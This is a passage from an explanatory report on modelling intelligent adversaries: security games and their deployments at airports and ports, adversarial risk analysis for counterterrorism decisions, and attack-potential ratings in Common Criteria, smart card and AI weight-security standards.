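A planner who assumes that each target has a 50 percent chance of attack will always guard the first and predict an average loss of 0.5 × 5, or 2.5. But the attacker sees that nobody ever guards the second target, so he attacks it and the loss is 5.

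Now suppose the guard spends a share c of the time at the first target and the rest at the second. The expected loss is 10(1 − c) if the attacker chooses the first target and 5c if he chooses the second. He picks the target with the larger expected loss, so the defender does best by making the two equal, with c = 2/3.

| Share of time at the first target | Expected loss if he attacks the first | Expected loss if he attacks the second | Loss after he chooses |
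|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 66.7% | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The attack probability now depends on the defence. If the guard spends 66 percent of the time at the first target, the attacker is certain to attack it, but at 67 percent he is certain to attack the second. Records of attacks under one schedule would therefore be a poor guide to attacks under the other.

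### Payoffs, coverage and equilibrium

Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, set out the general model. The coverage of a target, c, is the probability that a guard is protecting it. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if the attacked target is covered and one for each side if it is not. The defender's expected payoff from an attack on a target is

c × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (payoff if not covered),

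and the attacker's has the same form. The game need not be zero-sum. An attacker might, for instance, value the publicity from a failed attack that costs the defender little.

The usual solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which meets three conditions. The attacker chooses a target that gives him the highest expected payoff under the defender's coverage. If several targets tie, he chooses the one that is best for the defender. No other coverage would leave the defender better off once the attacker had responded to it. The tie rule is usually reasonable because the defender can shift the coverage very slightly to make the attacker strictly prefer that target.

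To find the equilibrium of a small game, a computer finds, for each target, the coverage that is best for the defender while making that target the attacker's best option. It then picks the result that is best for the defender. Real problems are harder because guards have to follow feasible routes. In their 2015 review *From physical security to cybersecurity*, Sinha, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of 20 air marshals and 1,000 flights, for which there are more than 10⁴¹ possible schedules. An algorithm called ASPEN avoids listing them all. It finds the best random mixture of a few schedules, adds another schedule that would improve the mixture, and repeats this until no schedule would help.

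The defender can gain by committing first. In a small example from An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, one player gets a payoff of 3 if both sides choose at the same time, but 4.5 by committing first to an even chance of either action, because the commitment changes the other side's best reply. The standard reason for assuming that a defender can commit, given in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), is that an attacker who watches for a period learns the schedule and the defender gains a reputation for keeping to it.

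### Defences the attacker can see

A government can change a guard's position randomly each day, but it cannot hide a national vaccine stockpile. Gerald Brown, Matthew Carlyle and Kevin Wood of the Naval Postgraduate School designed a three-stage model for defences that the attacker can see, which the National Research Council included in its 2008 review of the bioterrorism assessment. First, the government chooses a set of defences within its budget. Second, the attacker observes them and chooses the most damaging attack. Third, the government limits the damage with what it has already bought, so it can distribute a vaccine only if it stocked one in the first stage.

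If d is the defence, a the attack and m the response, the government chooses d to minimise

the largest value, over all attacks a, of [damage(d, a) − the most that any response m can save].

In the earlier example from the dispute over attack probabilities, an attempt with biological agent A kills 500 people on average and one with agent B kills 400. Suppose the government can afford either a treatment that cuts deaths from A by 90 percent or mobile hospitals that halve deaths from both agents. With the treatment, the attacker switches to B and kills 400. With the hospitals, he uses A and kills 250, so the hospitals are the better choice under the three-stage model. Under an event tree with a fixed 90 percent chance of A, the treatment would be the better choice, with 85 predicted deaths compared with 245 for the hospitals.

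The model needs the same kind of data on damage and resources as the original assessment, but it does not need experts to predict which attack terrorists will choose. The National Research Council called the model very conservative because it makes the government prepare for the worst possible attack, which the Council considered good management.

### What deployed systems have shown

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a system called ARMOR in August 2007 to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. They had previously run one checkpoint a day in a repeating sequence, which an observer could have learned. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reviews the evidence that ARMOR was an improvement.

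According to the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams patrolling uniformly at random. This calculation assumes that attackers have the payoffs and behaviour that ARMOR attributes to them, so it cannot test those assumptions. A better test comes from laboratory experiments in which paid volunteers tried to steal pirates' gold in a game. ARMOR's method did better than uniform random guarding in every condition, including when the players could not observe the guards' strategy. But volunteers playing for small sums may not choose targets as terrorists would.

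The evidence from the airport itself is weak. In January 2009, seven stops at checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues called this encouraging but not conclusive. They had no comparable figures from before ARMOR, and a larger budget had meanwhile allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once. People who carry guns to an airport also may not be planning an attack. The researchers acknowledged that they could not measure deterrence directly, since nobody can count attacks that did not happen. The evaluation was also not independent, because Milind Tambe, whose team had developed ARMOR, helped write it. According to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016), the system later moved to a company run by his former students.

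The US Coast Guard has used PROTECT to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, compared patrols before and after its introduction. Earlier patrols were sparse on one day of the week and frequent on another, and on some days crews visited valuable targets less often than minor ones. Under PROTECT, the schedule no longer had a sparse day, and crews visited the valuable targets steadily. A Coast Guard team role-playing as terrorists judged that deterrence had improved.

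These results are good evidence that the schedules became less predictable, but it is harder to say whether the port became safer. There were no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT, and crews reported more of it afterwards, which An and colleagues took as support for the system. But the crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, and reports could have increased because crews paid closer attention or because crime rose.

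The strongest field evidence comes from a trial of ticket inspections on the Los Angeles metro, which had a comparison group and enough offences to count. Sinha and colleagues report in their 2015 review that, over 21 days of patrols, a game-theoretic schedule caught significantly more fare evaders than a uniform random schedule supplemented with officers' own information. The trial does not show how well the method works against terrorists, who attack rarely and may plan for months.

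The same review reports no comparable field measurement for IRIS or PAWS. IRIS has scheduled US air marshals on international flights since 2009. PAWS predicts where poachers will strike and plans rangers' patrols, and rangers tested it in a Ugandan national park in 2014. Poachers strike often enough for rangers to learn from their behaviour, but what they learn is not always right. Researchers ran an online game over 46 weeks in which players chose where to set snares in a park divided into 25 areas, nine of which had a ranger. The behavioural model behind PAWS performed poorly in every round, and a simpler model did better.

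### What if the payoffs are wrong?

Analysts can more easily estimate how many people an attack would kill than how much a terrorist would value it. Taylor and colleagues concede that if the payoffs can change in any way, so can the best schedule. But when they multiplied the defender's loss from every successful attack by four, ARMOR's checkpoint schedules changed little or not at all. This is a mild test because it leaves the relative importance of the targets unchanged.

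A small error about the attacker's payoffs can greatly increase the defender's loss. In an example from Sinha and colleagues' 2018 survey, two guards protect four targets, and in equilibrium they cover them with probabilities of one half, one third, one half and two thirds. The attacker's expected payoff is then zero at every target. Under the tie-breaking rule he attacks the first, where the defender loses only 0.5 on average. But if he values the fourth target slightly more than the analysts thought, he attacks that one, and the defender's average loss rises to about 4.7. A more cautious defender could always guard the fourth target and guard the third at least a third of the time, which would keep the average loss to at most 2 whatever the attacker's payoffs were.

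Defenders may also face several kinds of attacker. A Bayesian Stackelberg game, the kind ARMOR uses, gives each type its own payoffs and a probability. In the two-target example, suppose some attackers care only about the second target. The best schedule remains two thirds and one third unless these attackers make up more than two thirds of the total, in which case the guard should always stay at the second target. The planner now has to estimate the probability of each type of attacker instead of the probability of each attack. Taylor and colleagues found that ARMOR's checkpoint schedules outperformed uniform random ones for every mixture of two attacker types they tried. This suggests that ARMOR can beat uniform random schedules, a rather weak alternative, without a precise estimate.

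### What if the attacker does not choose the best target?

Real attackers may misjudge the odds or settle for a target that is good enough. In a quantal response model, an attacker is more likely to choose better targets but sometimes chooses worse ones. If G is his expected gain from a target, the probability that he attacks it is

e^(λG) ÷ the sum of e^(λG) over all targets.

Here λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best target, not a failure rate. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best one. If the guard in the two-target example spends 80 percent of the time at the first target, the attacker's expected gain is 2 from the first target and 4 from the second. He attacks the second target with probability 0.73 if λ is 0.5, and 0.95 if λ is 1.5.

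Researchers have fitted models of this family to people's choices in laboratory and online games, but for PROTECT there were no terrorist decisions to fit. An and colleagues used the port's payoff data and advice from Coast Guard experts to set a range of 0.5 to 4 for λ, then chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result across that range. In simulations, the resulting schedule did better over the range than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker, and its advantage grew when crews did not follow the schedule exactly. These are useful checks on the choice of λ, but they all rely on the assumption that terrorists behave as some quantal response model predicts.

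Robust methods make weaker assumptions about the attacker. Monotonic maximin assumes only that he is more likely to choose a target that offers him more, and finds the best defence against the worst behaviour consistent with that. URAC also allows for errors in the payoffs, in the guards' execution of the schedule and in the attacker's observations. The planner supplies a range for each, and the algorithm finds the schedule that gives the defender the best outcome in the worst case within those ranges. Like Brown and Cox's uncertainty sets, these methods protect the defender only if their assumptions hold.

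### What if he sees too little, or too much?

An attacker may strike without having studied the defender's schedule. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) cautions that a strong Stackelberg equilibrium is appropriate only if the attacker can observe the defender's past actions. In a zero-sum game, whether the attacker can observe them doesn't change the defender's best guaranteed result, because the standard solutions all have the same value. For other games, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that the Stackelberg schedule is also an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who observes nothing, provided he can strike only one target and the guards' possible schedules meet a certain condition. The result does not extend to attackers who can strike several targets at once, so the paper also models a defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching.

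An attacker who can see where the guard is each day is more dangerous than one who knows only the percentages, so the random schedule is useful only while each day's draw stays secret. Under the two-thirds schedule, the guard is at the first target two thirds of the time, and the attacker destroys the second. The other third of the time, the guard is at the second target, and the attacker destroys the first. The average loss is (2/3) × 5 + (1/3) × 10, or 6.67, twice the game's predicted loss. Against this attacker, the guard should always stay at the first target.

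### What the value of a game can certify

The value of the two-target game, 3.33, is an upper limit on the average loss per attack. It holds whatever the attack probability, even if the attacker is irrational, provided that the defender has valued the targets correctly, the guard always stops an attack on the guarded target, and the attacker cannot see the day's draw. The example with four targets shows that in a game that is not zero-sum, the equilibrium value also depends on the attacker's payoffs, so the defender has to calculate the worst case separately.

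Like Parnell's decision tree, the game leaves out how often attacks occur, so its value is not a frequency. An and Tambe describe the games for protecting airports and ports as "single-shot", because one attack ends the game.

The schedule that minimises the worst-case loss also does not minimise the chance of a successful attack. When the guard spends two thirds of the time at the first target, an attack on the second succeeds two thirds of the time. Dividing the guard's time equally would cut the highest chance of success to one half, but would raise the worst average loss to 5. A regulator who counted only successful attacks would prefer the equal division, even though it leaves the more valuable target less protected.

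Analysts can include the decision to attack in the game by giving the attacker the option of not attacking, as Taylor and colleagues suggest. Suppose that mounting an attack takes 4 off his payoff. Under the two-thirds schedule he would gain only 3.33 before that deduction, so he doesn't attack. Under equal division he would gain 5, so he attacks. Analysts can therefore use the game to predict whether this attacker will strike, if they know the size of the deduction. To predict how many attacks will occur in a year, they would also need to know how many such attackers there are and how often each can try.

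## Can an attack probability be derived from the adversary's own decision problem?

A defender who knows what an attacker stands to gain and lose can use a security game to predict whether the attacker will strike. Defenders usually know this only roughly. Adversarial risk analysis represents their uncertainty as probability distributions and uses them to calculate how likely an attack is under each possible defence. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) introduced the method in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, with auctions as the main application, and later wrote a book about it with the same title (Banks, Rios and Insua, 2015).

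*Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) had already estimated the likelihood of each attack from its expected value to the attacker, so the estimate changed when the defences changed.

### The procedure

*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua, 2012) applies the method to several standard problems. If the attacker can see the defence before acting, the steps are as follows.

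1. Write down the defender's decision problem: the available defences, the possible results of an attack and how bad each result would be.
2. Write down the attacker's decision problem as the defender imagines it, including the option of not attacking.
3. Put a probability distribution on everything the defender does not know about the attacker, such as how much he values success and how likely he thinks it is.
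4. For one defence, draw a value from each distribution and work out the best option for an attacker with those values. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which he attacks is the attack probability for that defence.
5. Do the same for every other defence, then choose the one with the best expected result for the defender.

The analyst can base the distributions in the third step on past attacks, intelligence or expert judgement. If the defender knows nothing, the analyst can use a "noninformative" distribution, which favours no value over another.

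### A worked example

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.6 if the target is undefended and 0.2 if it is defended. Success is worth 1 to the attacker and failure 0. Attacking also takes money and effort and carries a risk of arrest. The defender thinks the total burden on the attacker is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

The attacker's cost is drawn at random, and he attacks if his chance of success is greater than that cost. His chance of success is 0.6 against an undefended target and 0.2 against a defended one. If his cost is 0.1, he attacks whether or not the target is defended. At 0.4 he attacks only an undefended target, and at 0.8 he does not attack. The cost is below 0.6 in 60 percent of draws and below 0.2 in 20 percent, so the attack probability is 0.6 without the defence and 0.2 with it.

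| | Attack probability | Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Defended | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Defended, with the attack probability fixed at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

An analyst who kept the attack probability at 0.6 would overestimate the remaining risk by a factor of three by ignoring deterrence. If a successful attack would cost the defender $100 million and the defence costs $30 million, the analyst would reject the defence because they would count average savings of only $24 million, when it actually saves $32 million.

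A fixed attack probability can overstate or understate a defence's value, depending on what else the attacker can do. In the earlier bioterrorism example, it overstated the stockpile's value because the attacker could switch to another biological agent. Here it understates the defence's value because the attacker's only alternative is to do nothing.

This example can be solved without simulation, but simulation is usually easier when several quantities are uncertain. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, a set of slides by Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), uses 1,000 draws in one example. That many draws would usually estimate an attack probability of 0.6 to within about 0.03.

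### How it differs from game theory

Standard game theory assumes that payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them and each knows the other knows them. If the attacker's cost were commonly known to be 0.5, a game-theoretic model would predict that the attacker would always attack an undefended target and never attack a defended one. Adversarial risk analysis requires only the defender's beliefs, and its probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 average over all the costs the defender considers possible.

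Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, consider game theory's assumption of common knowledge unrealistic in security, where adversaries conceal information. They also complain that game theory tends to recommend expensive protection against the worst an opponent could do, and that a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them. They concede that none of these criticisms is decisive and that game theorists have worked hard to answer them.

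One answer is the Bayesian Stackelberg game, which allows for several types of attacker. If every possible cost in the worked example counts as a type, the game leads to the same defence as adversarial risk analysis. Banks and colleagues show that this holds generally when the attacker sees the defence before he acts. The remaining difference is that the game takes the probabilities of the types as given and known to both sides, whereas adversarial risk analysis provides a way to build them from the defender's beliefs. When the attacker cannot see the defence, the two methods may recommend different defences.

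### What he thinks the defender thinks

An attacker who cannot see the defence has to guess it, so the defender needs a probability distribution for that guess. The guess depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects him to do, which depends on what he thinks the defender believes about him, and so on. Game theory avoids this regress by assuming common knowledge. Rios and Rios Insua instead add layers of beliefs while the defender has information for them, then finish with a noninformative distribution. They accept the result only if a sensitivity test shows that it does not depend too heavily on that last distribution.

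Level-k reasoning stops the regress at a fixed depth. A level-0 player chooses without considering the opponent. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on. According to Banks and colleagues, experiments indicate that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

Suppose again that a guard can protect only one of two targets, worth 10 and 5, and that the attacker cannot watch him beforehand. A level-1 attacker assumes the guard picks a target at random, so he attacks the more valuable one. A level-2 attacker assumes the guard expects a random attack and therefore protects the more valuable target, so he attacks the other. If the defender thinks the attacker is 70 percent likely to be level 1 and 30 percent likely to be level 2, the attack probabilities are 70 percent for the more valuable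 target and 30 percent for the other.

With these probabilities, the guard should always protect the more valuable target. The expected loss is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, below the 3.33 guaranteed by the random schedule from the security game. But the loss rises to 5 if the attacker is level 2. Always guarding that target does better on average only if the chance of a level-2 attacker is below two thirds. Adversarial risk analysis can therefore outperform an equilibrium strategy when the defender understands the attacker, but it gives up the equilibrium strategy's guaranteed limit on expected loss.

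### Undercover marshals

Rios and Rios Insua apply the method, with illustrative inputs, to a decision about whether the US Department of Homeland Security should put undercover marshals on all flights over US territory. Hijackers cannot tell beforehand whether it has done so.

The department values each outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. If no hijacking succeeds, the outcome is worth 100 without marshals and 80 with them, because marshals are costly. If a hijacking succeeds, the outcome is worth 10 without marshals and 0 with them. The department thinks an attempt would succeed with probability 0.8 without marshals and 0.1 with them. If q is the probability that terrorists attempt a hijacking, the expected values are

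- without marshals: 100 − 72q
- with marshals: 80 − 8q.

Marshals are therefore the better choice if q is above about 0.31.

To estimate q, the department considers two classes of terrorist, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. For the first class, a successful hijacking is worth between 50 and 100 to the terrorists, most likely close to 100, and a failed one is worth 0. Not attacking is worth between 0 and 50, most likely close to 0. They estimate their chance of success at between 0 and 0.5 if marshals are on board, and between 0.5 and 1 if not. The example then adds a nested model of what they think the department will do.

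In a case like this, the department can decide without the nested model, because it does not need to know what the terrorists believe about its plans. Even if terrorists of the first class were certain that marshals were on board, the input distributions imply about a 60 percent chance that they would attempt a hijacking. Any doubt about the marshals makes an attempt more attractive to them. The first class alone therefore makes q at least 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, so the department should use marshals whatever the second class does.

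The 60 percent attack probability in this calculation follows largely from the assumption that terrorists gain little by doing nothing. A group that was content to wait would have a much lower attack probability.

### Where do the distributions come from?

An old objection to this kind of analysis is that nobody has a good way to assign probabilities to an adversary's actions. Rios and Rios Insua trace this objection to the game theorist John Harsanyi. Adversarial risk analysis replaces a direct judgement of these probabilities with judgements about the adversary's values, beliefs and way of deciding, which can also be wrong. The table shows the worked example with different beliefs about the attacker's cost.

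| The defender thinks the cost is equally likely to be anything | Attack probability, undefended | Attack probability, defended | Chance of a successful attack, undefended | Chance of a successful attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| from 0 to 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

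In the first three rows, the defence cuts the chance of a successful attack by a factor of 7.5 to 9, although the remaining risk varies fourfold. The comparison between defences is therefore more reliable than the absolute figures, as it was for the experts' rankings of terrorist attacks. The last row has the same average cost as the first but no remaining risk. With the defence in place, the risk depends on how likely the attacker's cost is to be below 0.2. Only an unusually determined attacker has such a low cost, and we cannot infer how common such attackers are from what a typical attacker is like.

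The method's proponents do not claim that the distributions can be exact. In principle, people can determine their own probabilities by considering a long series of imaginary bets, but the book's chapter *Auctions* (2015) acknowledges that such precision is impossible in practice and that people use shortcuts. The proponents argue that smaller questions are easier to answer than one large one. Merrick and Parnell (2011) support this in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, where they compared several methods on the problem of screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that estimating an attacker's choices directly is complex, especially when he adapts to the defences, and that adversarial risk analysis helps to break the task down.

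Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested how well people's direct forecasts match their answers to the smaller questions. In April 2019 they asked 96 volunteers about three possible events in the following 30 days, including whether the British prime minister, Theresa May, would call an election. For each event, the volunteers estimated three probabilities:

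- that the person would act
- that the action would succeed
- the lowest chance of success at which the person would act.

The third number has the same role as the cost in the worked example. A volunteer who estimated the chance of success to be above this minimum should have judged action to be more likely than not.

About 30 percent of the direct forecasts conflicted with the volunteer's own answers to the other two questions, and nearly 64 percent of the volunteers had at least one such conflict. When Gomez and colleagues asked for the forecast again at the end, most of the conflicts remained. This is good evidence that people do not reliably work through an opponent's decision in their heads, which is what the 2006 bioterrorism assessment required of its experts. The conflicts do not show which answer was closer to the truth. The researchers also scored the forecasts against what happened,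 but three events are too few to establish accuracy, and none was an attack.

Validation is even harder for terrorism, because a defender sees only what happens under the current defence, not how many attacks there would have been under another. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists adversarial risk analysis as suitable for problems with one or a few intelligent adversaries. It also warns that expert judgement is often the only information about such risks, and that experts' biases affect the results.

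### Attackers who do not maximise

The worked example assumes that the attacker always takes the option with the highest expected value. Guikema, McLay and Rothschild (2012) point out that this assumption, which game theory shares, is known to be a poor description of how people decide.

In 2002, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema proposed a model in which the probability of each attack is proportional to its expected value for the attacker. If one attack is worth 0.6 to him and another 0.4, he chooses the first 60 percent of the time. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected value would always choose the first. In their method, an attack probability can fall between 0 and 1 because the defender is uncertain about the attacker's values, even if the attacker does not choose at random.

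The defender can allow for both by giving a probability to each way the attacker might decide. Banks and colleagues suggest, for example, one third each for seeking an equilibrium, level-0 thinking and level-1 thinking. In the worked example, if the defender thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the attacker will strike regardless of the odds, the attack probability for the defended target rises from 0.2 to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.36, and the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.04 to 0.072. This is a reasonable reply to the objection, but the defender has to guess one more number.

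### Applications and extensions

Researchers have applied the method to piracy off Somalia, railway security and insider threats, among other problems. In *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity* (2014), the attacker can easily see whether a company has stopped drilling, but can hardly tell whether it has shared the risk with others or accepted it. Brown and Cox had criticised conventional terrorism assessments for leaving out such differences in what the attacker knows. The model can represent them, but only if the defender thinks of them first.

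Gil and Parra-Arnau (2019), in *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, consider whether a security agency should use an automatic classifier alongside the human investigators who look for terrorists among visitors to certain websites. Under their model, the agency should generally be more cautious about using the classifier than under standard game theory, but the model takes more computation. They conclude that their model outperforms the game-theoretic one, but the study is theoretical, so it cannot show which model better predicts what real suspects would do.

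More recently, *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to choosing a route. A traveller pays to cross each link of a network and collects a reward at each new stop, while an opponent can reduce the rewards. A military convoy faces a similar problem. The traveller benefits from a probability distribution for the opponent's choices and accurate beliefs about the costs and rewards.

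The method also extends to attacks on machine-learning systems. Banks and colleagues cite work from 2019 that uses it to protect classifiers from people who alter the input to fool them, as a spammer does by rewording a message to get past a filter. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) likewise treats the attacker's changes to the input as a random process, so that the calculation includes the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's strategy. Two established defences are limiting cases of this framework: adversarial training, in which developers train a model on altered inputs, and randomised smoothing, which combines a model's answers to many noisy copies of an input. Such attackers break the usual assumption that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and measured failure rates also depend on that assumption.

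### What kind of probability comes out

The attack probability of 0.2 in the worked example is the defender's degree of belief. The attacker knows his own cost and has no need to randomise, but the defender is uncertain about that cost. The probability also applies to one particular defence. If a stronger defence cut the chance of success to 0.05, the attack probability would also fall to 0.05, even though the attacker had not changed.

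This matters when a defender wants to predict attacks over several opportunities. Suppose one attacker has ten opportunities to attack the target and his cost stays the same. He attacks all ten times if his cost is below 0.2 and never attacks otherwise, so the probability of at least one attack is still 0.2. If ten attackers with independent costs have one opportunity each, that probability is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The expected number of attacks is two in both cases.

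Engineers would use the second calculation for a part that fails independently on one demand in five. It would be badly wrong for a single attacker, and it would ignore how much the defender learns from the attacker's first decision. If he attacks, his cost must be below 0.2, so the probability that he will attack at the next opportunity rises from 0.2 to 1. If he does not attack, it falls to 0. As with a security game, to predict the number of attacks per year, the defender needs to know how many attackers there are and how many opportunities they have. The chance of a year without any attack also depends on how similar the attackers are.

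## How do security standards rate protection without an attack frequency?

A bank that issues smart cards does not know how many criminals will try to break them. Security games and adversarial risk analysis do not supply this number either. But the bank can pay a laboratory to attack a card and report what the attack required. Many security standards likewise rate protection by what an attacker would need to succeed, rather than by how often someone is expected to attack.

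The most detailed of these ratings is attack potential, which scores the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires. It is part of the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) explains why the score excludes the likelihood of an attack. Strong motivation suggests that an attack is imminent, and a lack of motivation suggests that none will come, but between these extremes it is "difficult to derive a probability of an attack occurring from motivation". Developers consider motivation when they decide how capable an attacker their product should withstand, and evaluators then score the attack.

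### Scoring an attack

Evaluators give points for five factors and add them up.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find, prepare and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; with each further month the score rises to 7, 10, 13, 15 and then 17; more than half a year 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
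| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Knowledge is "restricted" if the developer shares it with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, and "critical" if only a few individuals have it. Access is "easy" if the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples, and "difficult" if he needs at least a month or at least a hundred samples. If he cannot get enough access, evaluators treat the attack as impossible in that setting. The factors can substitute for each other. Better equipment may save time, for example, so evaluators score the least demanding combination.

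These points come from the 2022 edition. The method is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 18045, whose current edition is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). The main changes listed in that edition are to terminology and evaluators' tasks, and include no new points.

The total determines which of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the product can meet.

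| Total for a successful attack | Attack potential required | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 |

Suppose an attack takes two weeks and requires a proficient attacker, restricted information, moderate access and specialised equipment. Its score is 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4, or 16, so a product that falls to it can meet level 3 but not level 4, however many harder attacks the product resists. The rating depends only on the easiest successful attack, whereas an engineer's risk calculation adds up the risk from every scenario.

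A product that passes may still have known weaknesses. At level 5, only an attacker rated above High could exploit them. The levels also differ in how thoroughly evaluators search. At levels 1 and 2, they need to search only security bulletins and similar public sources. From level 3, they also search conference papers and university theses, and at levels 4 and 5 they must examine the developer's design documents according to a plan.

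### A smart card attack, step by step

An attack that takes an expert several weeks to find may take an amateur an afternoon to repeat from published instructions. The general method adds the two efforts into one score. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a guide for European evaluators, scores them separately. "Identification" covers developing the attack and showing that it works, and "exploitation" covers repeating it on another card. Evaluators assume that a different attacker repeats it, using full instructions from the first.

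Thiebeauld (2015) scored an attack that uses statistical analysis to extract a secret encryption key from a secure chip. In such attacks, the attacker typically measures the chip's power consumption during many encryptions and looks for the key that best explains the measurements.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
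| Knowledge | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The scores for the two phases add up to 26. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, a smart card with a score of 16 to 20 resists attackers with Basic potential. The potential rises to Enhanced-Basic at 21 to 24, Moderate at 25 to 30 and High at 31 or more. These names refer to the attacker the card withstands, whereas the names in the general table refer to the attacker who succeeds. At 26, the card withstands a Moderate attacker, which is enough for level 4 but not for level 5.

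If someone published a program that let a layman repeat the attack, expertise for exploitation would fall from 2 to 0, the total would fall to 24, and the card would drop to level 3. If the designers instead added countermeasures that made each extraction take more than a month, time for exploitation would score 8 rather than 3, and the total of 31 would just reach level 5.

A secret that all cards share lowers the score much more. If the first attacker extracts a master key that works for every card, later attackers have nothing left to do, so the guide normally awards no points for exploitation. The total would then be 17, which is only Basic resistance. This is one way the scheme accounts for failures shared by many copies.

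Under the general table, the same attack scores 25 even with unlimited access: 4 for a month of work, 6 for an expert, 11 for critical knowledge and 4 for specialised equipment. That would be enough for level 5, but the attack falls short of that level under the smart card table. Scores are therefore comparable only within one table. Common Criteria states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a given technology.

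Standards bodies are now working on an attack-potential table for some AI systems. ISO/IEC (2026) lists one project on evaluating AI functions under the Common Criteria and another on attack potential for deep learning. The second project, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, covers image recognition for uses such as face recognition and autonomous driving. Such a table could rate how hard it is to fool a car's camera with an altered road sign. Because it would rate an outsider's effort, it would not measure whether a model would misbehave by its own choice.

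### Levels named after attackers

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, describes the attacker directly instead of adding up points. Its four security levels combine the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation (Braband, 2016, *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*). In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND proposed a similar scale for AI, with five levels of protection for a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

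| Level | IEC 62443: protection against | RAND: protection against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | Amateurs: roughly one person, several days and $1,000 |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation | Professional opportunists: one person, several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, specific skills and moderate motivation | Criminal syndicates and insiders: ten people, several months and $1 million |
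| 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, specific skills and high motivation | Routine operations by leading state agencies: 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | No such level | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

The same level number on the two scales does not mean the same protection. RAND's figures make its levels easier to apply than a vague term like "moderate resources" would. But the figures describe a whole operation, and nobody can test a company's defences by having a thousand people attack them for several years. A claim to meet the highest level must therefore rest largely on expert judgement about which measures would stop such an operation.

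A factory operator using IEC 62443 can choose a separate level for each of the standard's seven groups of requirements, which include user identification, data confidentiality and availability. The operator might want level 3 for integrity but only level 1 for confidentiality, since encrypting everything can complicate the testing and maintenance of safety equipment. With four levels for each group, there are 4⁷, or 16,384, possible combinations.

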